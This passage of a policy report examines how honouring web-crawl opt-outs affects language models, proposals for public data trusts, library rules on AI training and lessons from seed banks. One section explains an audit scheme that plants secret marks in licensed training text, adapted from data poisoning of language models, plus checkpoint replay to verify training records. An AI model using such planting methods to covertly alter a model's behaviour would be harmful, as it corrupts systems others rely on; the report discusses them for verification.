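A much higher share of C4, 45%, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling. If European courts decide that software can now read a refusal in ordinary language, a question Hamburg's higher court left open, the share of text that companies may not mine without permission could be closer to 45% than to the lower figure.

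*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025, robots.txt restrictions covered 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% for C4 because the collections differ, but neither suggests that opt-outs have removed most of the text.

Restrictions have kept spreading since then, and hundreds of news sites now limit the Internet Archive or appear in Common Crawl's opt-out registry. These blocks also make restrictions harder to measure. Fan and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the history of robots.txt files, but had to leave out the Guardian because they could not get its file there.

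### What an English model loses

Fan and colleagues also tested how honouring opt-outs affects a model. They trained one model on unmodified FineWeb-Edu and another on a version that excluded sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages captured years before the block. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. A third model's training data excluded the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens and hardly changed the average.

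The tests could have missed a real loss, because models this small have little knowledge to lose. On one test with five possible answers, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The model trained without opted-out text is slightly ahead overall only because of a test with two possible answers, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, the model trained on all the text would lead by 0.3 points. Both leads are too small to mean much. The model trained without opted-out text had a more noticeable weakness with facts from tables and lists, and with false statements written to be misleading.

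To test specialist fields, the researchers took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites. They trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked sites from one field:

| Blocked sites added back | Medical research questions | Public health and science claims | School science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% | 90.0% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% | 90.2% |
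| Medical | 63.0% | 46.9% | 90.0% |
| Maths and science | 61.6% | 45.6% | 90.0% |

Only the medical sites consistently improved results in their own field, by about two points. A few large sites, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, hold much of the medical text, and a developer who leaves them out has fewer good substitutes. But the blocked medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from maths and science, so the experiment was much more likely to show an effect in medicine. The science test mostly measures factual knowledge and would not show a loss of reasoning ability.

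News seems easy to replace because other sites repeat it. The researchers looked for pages that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. Removing the opted-out sites cut the share of such pages by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished on sites that don't block crawlers. This explains why the model lost so little and shows how weakly the opt-out protected the newspaper.

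The researchers also report that the model trained with opt-outs honoured lost some knowledge specific to the Times. It correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions about Times articles, compared with 28.9% for the other model. Each question had four answer choices, so both scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### What a Norwegian model gains

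Norway's Mímir project tested the effect of adding protected text rather than removing it. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 28 tasks. They grouped the tasks into nine skills, including translation, summarising and reading comprehension, and added up the nine scores.

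They trained one new model on a base collection of 40 billion words, which left out the protected books and newspapers, and another on an extended collection of 82 billion words, which included them. To separate the effects, they then trained the base model further on particular kinds of protected text.

| Protected text the model saw | Words of protected text | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
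| None (base model) | 0 | 414.0 | |
| Extended collection, from scratch | 27.2 billion | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books | 18.1 billion | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 billion | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | 408.2 | −1.4% |

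The 6.7% figure overstates the effect of protected text, because over a third of what was added to the extended collection, about 15 billion words, was web text, code and other unprotected material. The newspaper and book models also got about 16% more training than the base model, which could account for part of their results. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, though, since the fiction model got the same amount and did worse.

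Newspapers gave the largest benefit for their size, but it was narrow. They raised scores for Norwegian grammar and usage from 38 to 58 and for translation from 42 to 53. Together, these two gains were larger than the overall improvement, and reading comprehension and summarising got slightly worse.

Adding fiction lowered the model's scores for truthfulness and fairness, reading comprehension, summarising and translation, but also gave it the most varied writing of any model in the study. None of the 28 tasks involved writing a story or following a plot, and the researchers say that fiction needs tests of its own. The lower scores are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem against paying novelists. The paper describes fiction as the only addition that did harm, but its results also show a loss from adding translated books.

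The gain was only 0.6% when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model from a French developer, trained mostly on English. It scored 480.3 after further training on the base collection and 483.0 after further training on the extended collection. Mistral may already have learned most of what it could from the Norwegian books and newspapers. It may also have seen some of the same text, since its developer doesn't disclose its training data.

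The library built its published models on Google's base model, so its situation looks more like the test with the 0.6% gain than the one with the 6.7% gain. Newspapers may help Google's model more than they helped Mistral. But anyone who uses Mímir to justify the price of Norway's agreement with its newspapers should use the result that best matches how the library builds its models.

### Leaving out disputed text altogether

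Two larger projects show that developers can build useful models under strict rules, though neither measures exactly what the rules cost.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, code and old books. The team also searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons licence. They checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537, because on many of the others the licence covered only a picture or part of the text. Software that looks for licence notices would have accepted much text that wasn't open.

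They used the collection to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The Comma models perform about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar amounts of training on unlicensed text. They do well on knowledge and programming but less well on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few blogs and hobby pages. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models of similar size, such as Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, are much better. Open text on that scale doesn't exist, and even the Comma models had to be trained on some of their text several times.

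Apertus, a Swiss public project, keeps ordinary web pages but honours opt-outs. Its first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The project applied current robots.txt rules to older crawls (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). GPTBot was the most restricted crawler, and English lost more text than other languages. Developers working from web archives can therefore honour opt-outs made after the pages were crawled, even at this scale.

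The same rule applies to Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, which can also process images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version leads fully open models of its size on tests of knowledge and culture, but that fully open models in general still trail models whose makers publish only the finished product. Opt-outs may explain some of that gap, but so may money, computing power and training methods. Nobody has trained a second Apertus with the opted-out text, so how much performance is lost by leaving it out at this size is unknown.

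### Why the results differ, and what a steward could charge

The amount of text involved explains much of the difference between the Swiss and Norwegian findings. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of a very large English collection. In Norway, the protected books and newspapers contained two-thirds as many words as the entire base collection, which included text in other languages. English also has more substitutes, since many sites report the same facts, while a small language may have only one newspaper that covers a town.

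Larger models could lose either more or less than smaller ones when opt-outs are honoured. They memorise more of their training text, so they could lose more when a source is removed, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. But Mímir found that a model with extensive earlier training gained less from new text. No published experiment has settled which effect is stronger in the largest models.

A developer has no reason to pay more for text than it would cost to do without it. Suppose a training run costs $50 million and uses 10 trillion tokens, 8% of them from sites that refuse. If spending 2% more on computing would make up for losing those sites, permission to use all of them is worth at most $1 million, or a tenth of a cent for an 800-token article. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the sites, because Fan and colleagues found almost no general loss. Norway pays roughly 10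 cents per newspaper text each year, about a hundred times as much.

Legal risk can raise the price far above this level. Avoiding even a one-in-a-million chance of the maximum US statutory award of $150,000 is worth 15 cents, though only owners who registered the work in time can claim that award. A steward's income from general English text would therefore depend more on how courts rule on fair use than on how much the text improves a model. If training needs no permission, the steward could still charge for reliable delivery, proof of capture dates and a current list of opt-outs.

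The small effects in these experiments do not show what the whole archive is worth, because each publisher's text is easy to replace only while the other publishers' text remains available. If all the publishers withdrew together, the loss would be much greater than the sum of these effects, so a steward who negotiates for many owners can charge more than they could separately. The steward's case would be strongest in medicine and in small languages, where developers have fewer substitutes. Even there, Mímir suggests a limit on the price, because a developer who finds Norwegian text too expensive can start from a foreign model and do nearly as well.

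## What would a public trust over web text look like?

A steward that bargained for thousands of publishers would have considerable power and would need oversight to ensure it used that power for the benefit of others. Common Crawl's present form provides only weak oversight, since generally only its own directors and an attorney general can enforce its mission. Several writers have therefore proposed putting web text in trust. "Trust" can mean very different arrangements, and much depends on who owns the text to begin with.

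### Lake beds, copyrights and data

The public trust doctrine is an American rule about natural resources. In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of lake bed along Chicago's waterfront, and four years later it revoked the grant. In *Illinois Central v. Illinois* (1892) the Supreme Court ruled for the state, four to three, holding that a state owns the land under navigable water in trust for its people, who need the water for travel, trade and fishing. A legislature may hand over a small plot for a wharf, but it may not give up control of a whole harbour.

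Applied to web archives, a rule like this would stop a national library from selling one company the exclusive right to train on its entire collection. The public trust doctrine is also easier to enforce than charity law, at least in some states. In 1983 California's Supreme Court let a conservation group challenge Los Angeles over the water it took from streams that feed Mono Lake, and confirmed that any member of the public may bring such a case.

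The public trust doctrine applies to property that the state already owns, but the pages in a single monthly web crawl belong to millions of people and companies. A legislature that declared those pages public property would be taking them from their owners, and the US Constitution would require it to pay for them. The doctrine fits only text that nobody owns, such as old books and federal government pages. For everything else, lawmakers could borrow the doctrine's two best rules, the ban on giving away the whole resource and the public's right to sue, and write them into a law that sets up a steward.

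Private law has a different kind of trust, in which an owner transfers property to trustees, who hold the legal title but must manage the property for the beneficiaries. Copyright is property, so a newspaper could put its whole copyright, or only the right to license AI training, into a trust. Courts would enforce the trust, but it would cover only the owners who signed up, because nobody can put someone else's copyright into a trust.

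The trustees would also need to know whom they serve. They would have to seek a good price if the beneficiaries are publishers, but should favour wide access if the beneficiaries are the public, which would give publishers less reason to join. A charitable trust, which serves a public purpose instead of named people, could own an archive's servers and files, but it would have no more right than Common Crawl to license the articles.

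"Data trust" is a looser term. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, uses it for a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, which in practice may be a company with a board and contracts. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which a trustee controls pooled data and must act in the interests of the people it concerns. This suits personal data, because European law gives people rights over their records that a trustee can help them use. But someone who wrote a recipe blog in 2012 has few rights over it, besides copyright, that a trustee could exercise.

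A data trust can be adapted to web text, but calling an archive a trust gives it no new right to copy anything. A trust can, however, organise the archive's upkeep. Garrido-Merchán points out that hosting a dataset, documenting it and defending its licences take labour and money, which are both limited. A trust can set out who provides them and on what terms.

### A national trust that licenses developers

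The most detailed proposal, in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), is for a country with many AI companies, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, to create a national data trust. Its board would represent a range of social groups and report regularly to the legislature. The trust would crawl the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl's files, then clean and document the text and license it to commercial developers.

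Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their models into funds for the people whose work the models use or replace. The funds could, for example, give grants to artists. Canada does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs. Chan and colleagues favor a revenue share because the fund would grow as AI took over more paid work and the models brought in more revenue. The trust could also set other conditions, such as outside audits, whereas a single writer has no power to demand any of these terms.

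All of it depends on whether developers need the trust. Chan and colleagues don't want to ban crawling, which they consider infeasible and bad for research and archiving, so a company could still collect the newspaper's articles itself. They suggest three ways to bring companies in:

- A law could require the trust's authorisation for any commercial model trained on crawled text.
- The trust could award a label like Fair Trade's. This works only if enough customers care about the label to cover its cost, and the authors admit that this "remains to be seen".
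- The trust could offer cleaner text and less legal risk than a company would get from its own crawling.

Only the law would bind a large company that has its own crawler and already holds a copy of the 2019 web.

Copyright is a bigger gap in the plan. The trust would have to obey copyright law, and most crawled pages come with no licence. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could empower the trust to license such pages anyway, but they don't explain how. An extended collective licence like Norway's is one possible method, at least for news sites. Users of sites that prohibit crawling could choose to join. Chan and colleagues also consider having the government order technology companies to hand over citizens' data, such as emails and posts. This would add to the trust the private text that Villalobos and colleagues thought nobody should train on.

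### Checking that a developer used nothing else

If a developer signed a contract to train only on the trust's text, Chan and colleagues would check compliance in stages, beginning with secret marks in the text.

Each mark is a pair, an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The trust alters the training files so that a model trained on them will probably respond to xᵢ with yᵢ, and later tests the finished model on each input. A model that wasn't trained on the files would rarely produce the matching answers. If it had a 1% chance of matching each answer (an invented figure), its chance of matching at least 10 out of 20 would be less than two in a quadrillion.

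The idea comes from data poisoning, an attack in which someone plants text to make a model misbehave. The trust would need planted text that developers cannot find, that a model learns in a single pass, and that does not make the model noticeably worse. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method meets these requirements. Planted text is also false, so the trust would have to add it only to the copies it supplies to developers, not to the original WARC files.

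If the model gives the right answers, the developer has used the trust's text, but it may have used plenty of its own as well. The next check, called proof of learning, is meant to rule this out. During training, the developer saves a series of checkpoints

(Wᵢ, Iᵢ, Aᵢ) for i = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Wᵢ is the model's parameters at checkpoint i, Iᵢ lists the pieces of text used to reach them, and Aᵢ contains the other settings needed to repeat the work. The trust first tests whether W₀ is random, because a developer could otherwise start from a model it had already trained on other text. It then picks some of the checkpoints, trains from each one to the next on the listed text, and compares its result with the developer's. Hardware causes small differences, but a large difference means the record is false.

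Repeating every step would cost as much as the original training, so the trust can only repeat a sample. Suppose a $50 million run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and the developer used other text in 10 of them. Repeating 100 random intervals would cost about $5 million and have a 65% chance of including at least one of those 10. The method as first proposed would instead repeat the intervals in which the parameters changed most. Neither approach has a formal guarantee against forgery. The developer would also have to show its parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets, to the trust or to an inspector bound to secrecy.

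Finally, the trust has to know that customers are using the model it inspected. If the developer rents its computers, the trust can send the rental company a short code computed from the approved parameters, and the rental company can refuse to run a model with a different code. A developer with its own data centres avoids this check. In that case, the trust could ask the public model secret questions and compare the probabilities it gives with those of the approved model. This requires access to the approved parameters, and Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little without them. Companies keep updating their models after release, so the trust would have to keep checking.

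The requirement to use nothing else has become less practical since 2023 because developers now train on large amounts of synthetic text. An honest developer would have to deposit all of it with the trust for the proof to work. Chan and colleagues foresaw that synthetic text could weaken the trust's bargaining position and gave this as a reason to set one up soon. A simpler rule would charge any developer that uses the trust's text, whatever else it uses. The trust would then need only the secret marks or a right to inspect the developer's records.

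The authors also worry about who might take control of the trust. AI companies could lobby its board or buy off its members. A government could press it to supply text for an intelligence agency's model or to remove inconvenient facts. They suggest making the trust as independent as a central bank and funding it with part of the royalties. But a trust funded by a share of AI revenue would have a financial interest in AI companies selling more.

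### Sharing the text from before 2022

Burden and colleagues are more concerned with new AI companies than with payments to writers. They propose that holders of large stores of text from before 2022 should have to share them through a trusted body, such as an international organisation. Anyone who could show a need could apply for access. Fees would depend on how much the training mattered to a commercial product, and noncommercial research might pay nothing. Some of the money would maintain the collection, and some could go to its main contributors.

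The holders would receive compensation based on reasonable costs, not the price a monopolist could charge. Burden and colleagues compare this with the international treaty on plant genetic resources and with patents essential to a technical standard, which owners commonly have to license on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They also want a "data trustee" to gather whatever pre-2022 text survives elsewhere, and perhaps text up to 2024. Developers wouldn't necessarily get copies of the text. With federated learning, a developer sends its model to where the text is stored, trains it there and takes away only the parameter changes.

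A new law would be needed because competition law probably can't force this sharing. EU authorities can already act against a contract that stops a data holder from supplying others, and they can make data sharing a condition of approving a merger. Neither power applies to a company that just refuses to share its old messages. A newcomer would have to prove that the company dominates a market and abuses its position by refusing access, and the company could reply that copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy justify the refusal.

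Such cases take years, and a start-up funded by venture capital can't plan its business around winning one. Germany introduced a rule for data access claims in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. Even if the start-up won, the court would have to decide whether "access" means a copy, an online connection or federated learning, and at what price.

Common Crawl makes these claims even harder to win. European courts normally order a company to share only what its competitors cannot do without, and anyone can download billions of pre-2022 pages from it for free. The newcomer would have to show that private messages or documents offer something the public web does not.

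For web archives, the trustee is the more practical of the two proposals because it doesn't have to control what else a developer trains on. Its main danger is that it concentrates the data in one place. Burden and colleagues admit that one huge store could leak private data, that an intruder could deliberately contaminate it, and that its keepers would have to stay trustworthy for decades. Keeping copies at several independent institutions would reduce the risk of contamination, since an intruder would have to alter them all, but each extra copy could also leak.

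### How real arrangements have fared

Nobody has built either scheme. The closest real arrangements are smaller, and most held something other than web text.

| Arrangement | What it held | Who decided | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI pilots, UK, 2018–19 | Nothing yet; the plans covered city data, wildlife images and food waste | The ODI and its partners | The British government | Designs, but no working trust |
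| Sidewalk Labs, Toronto, 2018–20 | Nothing yet; the plan covered data from public places | The company proposed an independent board | Sidewalk Labs paid for the planning | Trust dropped in 2019, project in 2020 |
| EU data altruism organisations, since 2023 | Data that people and companies donate | Each organisation, under a national regulator | Each finds its own money | One registered after a year |
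| HathiTrust Research Center, since 2011 | Scanned books, including protected ones | HathiTrust and two universities | HathiTrust, the universities and grants | Worked for years; closing at the end of 2026 |
| Harvard's public-domain books, 2025 | Nearly 1 million books | Harvard | Microsoft and OpenAI | Available for download |

The Open Data Institute found plenty of interest in sharing data, but its pilots lasted only a few months and ended with reports. Its legal advisers thought trust law a poor basis for a data trust, partly because English law doesn't treat data itself as property.

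Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront and proposed an independent trust to approve data collection there. The company's privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned in October 2018 after learning that other companies would not have to remove identifying details from the data they collected. A year later, the public agency in charge of the waterfront made Sidewalk Labs give up the trust and leave data rules to public authorities. Residents had little reason to believe the trust would be independent, because the company that designed it also stood to use the data.

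Since September 2023, the EU has let nonprofits that collect donated data for the general good register as data altruism organisations if they keep records and meet rules on independence. A year later, only one organisation, an association in Catalonia, had registered. Registered organisations take on duties and get a logo, but the EU gives them no money and no design for a trust. They still have to persuade donors one at a time.

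The OA Book Usage Data Trust, which dealt with figures on how people use open-access e-books, had a board of trustees and met its early goals. But *OAEBUDT Partner Update* (Drummond, 2026) announced in March that the board had voted to retire the name and dissolve itself to make way for a broader scheme. A web archive is supposed to last for centuries, so it needs a plan for what happens to the collection when its governing body ends.

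### HathiTrust's locked room

HathiTrust, the group of university libraries that won the 2014 court case over book scanning, came closest to solving an archive's central problem by letting outsiders analyse protected text without giving them a copy.

The work took place at the HathiTrust Research Center (HTRC), run with Indiana University and the University of Illinois. At first, researchers could use only books out of copyright. In September 2018, the centre opened all 16.7 million items in the collection to computer analysis (HathiTrust, 2018).

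Ohio University Libraries' *Data Capsules* describes the "data capsule" each researcher got, a virtual computer with two modes. Maintenance mode had internet access so that the researcher could install software, but the books were available only in secure mode, which cut off the internet. The researcher ran the analysis and put the results on a separate drive, and staff inspected them before releasing them. HathiTrust's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* let the centre refuse to release any results and made the researcher responsible for judging whether the project was fair use.

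A capsule works well for counting words or tracing an idea through 10,000 novels, but much less well for AI training. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, and no inspector can read it to see whether it contains a chapter of someone's book. The centre would have to prompt the model with passages and check whether it continues them word for word.

The capsules lost their funding because many member libraries had rarely used the centre and HathiTrust wants to spend the money on tools for more of its readers, according to its *HTRC Transition FAQ*. HTRC told users that the capsules would stop after 30 September 2026, and the centre is due to close formally at the end of the year. The capsules were the only way to analyse HathiTrust's copyrighted books by computer. The legal right to do this research was not in doubt after 2014, but the institution that made it possible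 still depended on members who had other priorities.

A planned successor is a library-run collection of books that academic and nonprofit AI researchers could use in bulk. *The Public Interest Corpus* (Authors Alliance, 2026), which summarises more than a year of planning, recommended building it on an existing service and named HathiTrust as a natural candidate. *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026) reports that in August the Mellon Foundation awarded HathiTrust and two partners $5 million over five years for the work. The project, Transparent Books, will cover 19 million volumes and is limited to noncommercial uses, which include building specialised language models. Cohen, who helped plan it, wrote in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (2026) that the service should run in a secure environment and verify users' identities.

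A public trust will need good security. HathiTrust (2026) disclosed in March 2026 that the pirate site Anna's Archive was distributing 8.5 million of its items and offering a bounty for more. Some came from an attack on HathiTrust's systems in June 2025, and a smaller set probably came from scraping. But the largest set, all of it in the public domain, may have come from HathiTrust's own service for supplying datasets to researchers. HathiTrust does not mention the capsules in its account of the leak.

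Most of the leaked items were free of copyright. The University of Michigan Library found 1,308,601 of its own items among them, of which 75,687, or about 6%, were under copyright. Still, the leak shows that an archive can do little once a recipient has the files, so a steward should hand over complete copies only of text it could tolerate being leaked.

Harvard avoided that problem by choosing books that are out of copyright, so it needed no licences and no locked room. *Massively More Training Text*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Harvard's collection, *Institutional Books*, contains nearly a million volumes that Google had scanned, five times as many as Books3, a well-known collection of pirated books. The collection holds about 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of what the Swiss model Apertus trained on. Its weakness, like that of the Dutch library's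 public-domain text, is that very little of it is recent.

### The libraries' shared rules, and an objection

AI companies have been approaching libraries, often offering to pay for digitising rare collections in exchange for training rights. Leo Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's library, responded by organising a common position. Twelve American university libraries launched the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which took effect on 3 April and runs for one year. It covers manuscripts, archives and other special collections, and excludes books that many libraries own.

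Signatories agree to sort requests into retrieval (looking up documents to answer a question), fine-tuning, general training and evaluation. They negotiate digitisation separately from AI rights. They prefer retrieval because the documents stay with the library, which can withdraw them later, and they refuse broad commercial training by default. They also share a confidential record of the requests they receive. The record omits prices, and each library remains free to accept any offer, presumably because competitors who agree on prices or boycotts can break antitrust law.

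The reasoning is that once a model has trained on a set of letters, the library can't remove them from the model or trace an answer back to them. In *“AI答案经济”来临，图书馆如何守住知识的可信度？*, Lo gave Zhao (赵, 2026) the example of documents that Indigenous communities gave to his library. If a community later wants them closed, the library can't honour the request in a model that has already trained on them. Lo said more than 20 institutions, including the National University of Singapore, had joined by November. Other institutions have acted separately. Zhao reports that Oxford recently allowed OpenAI to train on historical documents from its Bodleian Library.

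Before the Statement took effect, Authors Alliance criticized the stricter Virginia policy behind it, the Archival AI Protocol. That policy denies access for training unless the AI system can trace its output to the source. It also asserts a "Right to Stop", which would let the library demand that a model be destroyed. Authors Alliance argues that no system can meet the tracing condition, which therefore amounts to a ban, because existing methods only estimate how much a document influenced an answer. It also objects to the "Right to Stop" on the grounds that a library wouldn't demand that a historian forget an archive after a disagreement.

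Authors Alliance accepts limits on particular documents that could hurt someone, such as interviews that might endanger living people. It objects to limits that depend on the visitor's technology. To enforce such limits, a library would have to find out who every user is and what they intend. Companies with lawyers would manage the paperwork, but small research groups would give up. Libraries have also long urged publishers not to restrict computer analysis by contract, and imposing similar limits themselves would weaken their case.

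The Statement partly addresses this. It does not require anyone to refuse, has no penalties and leaves libraries free to argue that training is fair use. A library can believe that a use is lawful and still decline to assist with it. In Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026), the policy director of the Association of Research Libraries defends both fair use for training and careful rules for sensitive collections.

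The Dutch national library offers a more practical defence of control. In a mailing-list discussion, *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, it explained that publishers let it put protected newspapers online only for private use and research. If AI companies ignore those terms, the publishers may end the arrangement, and ordinary readers would lose online access to the newspapers too.

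Authors Alliance itself is a partner in Transparent Books, which accepts only noncommercial uses and will therefore have to sort its users by purpose. The restriction probably exists because American courts are friendlier to noncommercial research. A steward may have to distinguish between commercial and noncommercial uses even if it would prefer not to.

The argument from trust is weaker for web archives than for manuscripts. A family that donates letters sets conditions and relies on the library to keep them. A newspaper whose 2019 article is in Common Crawl never donated it, and could set conditions only through its robots.txt. But a steward should treat some captures more like letters than like news, because they are now the only surviving copy of a page or contain things that people wrote for a few friends.

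### The parts a working steward needs

**Legal authority.** Without a new law, a steward can offer public-domain text, openly licensed text and the works of owners who sign up. To offer more, it needs a legal right to collect text, like the one Denmark gives its national library, and a right to license text for owners who never answered. Those owners should be able to withdraw. The same law should forbid exclusive deals over the collection and let users and copyright owners sue if the steward ignores its duties. The steward's own contracts can also restrict how the collection is used. Authors Alliance notes that the terms of the Google Books project sometimes limited what libraries could later do with the scans.

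A public trust would need funding that doesn't depend on popularity, such as a public grant or an endowment, to cover storage, deletion and services that few people use. HathiTrust's capsules, for example, were valuable to a few researchers but unimportant to most of the libraries that paid for them. Developers could also pay for bulk delivery. The steward should publish what each donor gives and be able to stay open if it loses the largest one.

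Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage data in the age of AI* proposes tiered access because cultural institutions built their services for people consulting one work at a time and now face demand for whole collections. A web archive could offer free bulk downloads of text that is safe to copy, single pages for readers, and a locked environment for analysing the rest. Developers who want to train on protected text would need a licence and would receive a numbered copy, so the steward could trace any leak. Small companies should get the same terms as large ones.

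**Deletion.** A steward can stop supplying an article and can tell every registered recipient to remove it from future training. It can't reliably remove the article from a finished model and shouldn't promise to. Owners who want to keep an article out of a model have to object before training starts, so the steward should announce large licences in advance and leave time for objections. Common Crawl can't give either kind of notice because its downloads are anonymous.

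**Audit.** Fully proving what went into a model is too expensive and too easy to evade for now. With a right to inspect training records and secret marks in the licensed copies, the steward would catch careless developers and some dishonest ones. Penalties could start with a warning and end with the loss of access, following the graduated sanctions that Garrido-Merchán lists among the features of long-lasting shared resources. An outside body should also be able to audit the steward, checking that deleted captures are gone, that similar applicants got similar answers, and that the steward's copy of the 2019 article still matches the one held elsewhere.

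## What do seed banks show about running a shared collection?

Plant breeders have shared a large collection of seeds under international rules for about twenty years. Genebanks store the seeds for research and breeding, and a breeder who wants wheat that resists a new disease can ask them for old varieties that may carry the trait. Burden and colleagues cite this system as a model for sharing human-written text.

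The best-known seed bank is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. It is a backup, and breeders cannot order seeds from it. Governments adopted a separate treaty in 2001 that sets out who may use seeds from the shared collection and what they owe. The backup has worked well. The treaty has also worked well for supplying seeds, but very poorly for collecting money for them.

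### The vault in Svalbard

Norway owns the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which it opened in 2008. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement between the Depositor and the Royal Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture* (2021) calls it a "safety net" for the world's seed collections. Genebanks send it duplicates of their seeds, which it keeps at −18 °C. It has room for 4.5 million samples of about 500 seeds each, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*.

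The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores seeds for genebanks for free, and its staff don't open the boxes, according to its website. The genebank that deposits seeds still owns them, and only that genebank can take them out. Breeders who want seeds have to ask the genebank, which supplies them from its own stock.

The vault accepts only seeds that the depositor shares under the treaty or that come from the depositor's own country, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A genebank therefore can't get a free backup of seeds it collected abroad while refusing to share them.

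The genebank of ICARDA, an international research centre for farming in dry regions, was the first to need its backup. ICARDA had its headquarters and genebank in Aleppo until the Syrian war forced it to move. On 23 September 2015, the Svalbard vault returned 38,073 samples to ICARDA's units in Morocco and Lebanon (Svalbard Global Seed Vault, 2017). ICARDA withdrew more samples in 2017 and 2019. It had to plant the seeds and harvest new ones before it could supply breeders again, and it has since sent fresh duplicates back to Svalbard.

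Nobody had to decide during the war who was entitled to the seeds, because ICARDA had never given up ownership. A web archive that kept a sealed copy abroad on the same terms would have the same advantage. It could also restore its collection much faster, since files can be copied in days but seeds take whole growing seasons to regrow.

A vault protects only against losing the collection, though. A sealed copy in the Arctic would not have let anyone read the UK Web Archive after the cyberattack on the British Library.

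### The treaty's shared pool

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture came into force in 2004 and has 155 members. Its shared pool covers 35 groups of crops and 29 species of forage plant, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). The pool includes wheat, rice and maize but not soybeans or tomatoes. Governments must include any public-domain seeds of the covered crops that they control. Seed companies may keep their collections private, much as technology companies do with their stores of old messages.

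A modern wheat variety can descend from dozens of older ones, collected in many countries. If a breeder had to negotiate with each country separately, the talks might never end, and nobody could say how much each ancestor had contributed. The treaty avoids both problems by using the same contract for everyone and sending payments to a common Benefit-sharing Fund. The fund pays for projects that help farmers in developing countries conserve and use crop diversity, and does not pay countries for the particular seeds they supplied.

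The pool also includes the collections of ICARDA and other centres in CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research institutes. For decades, countries had given these centres seeds on the understanding that breeders everywhere could use them, but the seeds' legal status was unclear. In 1994, twelve centres signed agreements with FAO that placed about half a million samples in trust for the international community. The centres promised not to claim ownership or seek intellectual property rights over the seeds, and to require the same promise from anyone who received them. In 2006, they began replacing these agreements with similar ones under the treaty.

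The 1994 agreements stopped the centres from acting like owners of the seeds and gave an outside body, FAO, a contract it could hold them to. They gave the centres no new rights over the seeds. Common Crawl could make a comparable promise today without a new law. For example, it could agree with a university or a library association never to sell exclusive access, which would let someone other than an attorney general hold it to its mission. But the agreement would not remove the copyright in the pages, a problem the seed centres did not have.

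### Paying for the upkeep

Seeds die slowly even in a freezer. A genebank has to test samples regularly and grow new seed when too few sprout. If it goes without money for several years, it may lose varieties that no longer exist anywhere else.

FAO and the CGIAR centres set up the Crop Trust in 2004 to provide steadier funding. It invests donations in an endowment and spends the returns on maintaining important collections. It also helps fund and run the Svalbard vault. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetically modified crops, points out that private companies sit on the Trust's Donor Council alongside governments and foundations. Companies that use the seeds can therefore have a voice in the body that pays to maintain them, but their past donations keep earning returns even if they never give again.

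The Crop Trust and the treaty's secretariat also run an emergency reserve for collections in danger. By late 2025, it had supported collections in Ukraine, Yemen and Sudan, among other countries.

### One payment under the contract

Suppose a seed company gets an old wheat variety from the pool, crosses it with its own plants and sells $10 million worth of the new variety a year. The standard contract offers two ways to pay.

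Under the first, the company owes 0.77% of its sales of the new variety, but only if it restricts other breeders from using that variety for further research and breeding, for example with a patent:

0.77% × $10 million = $77,000 a year

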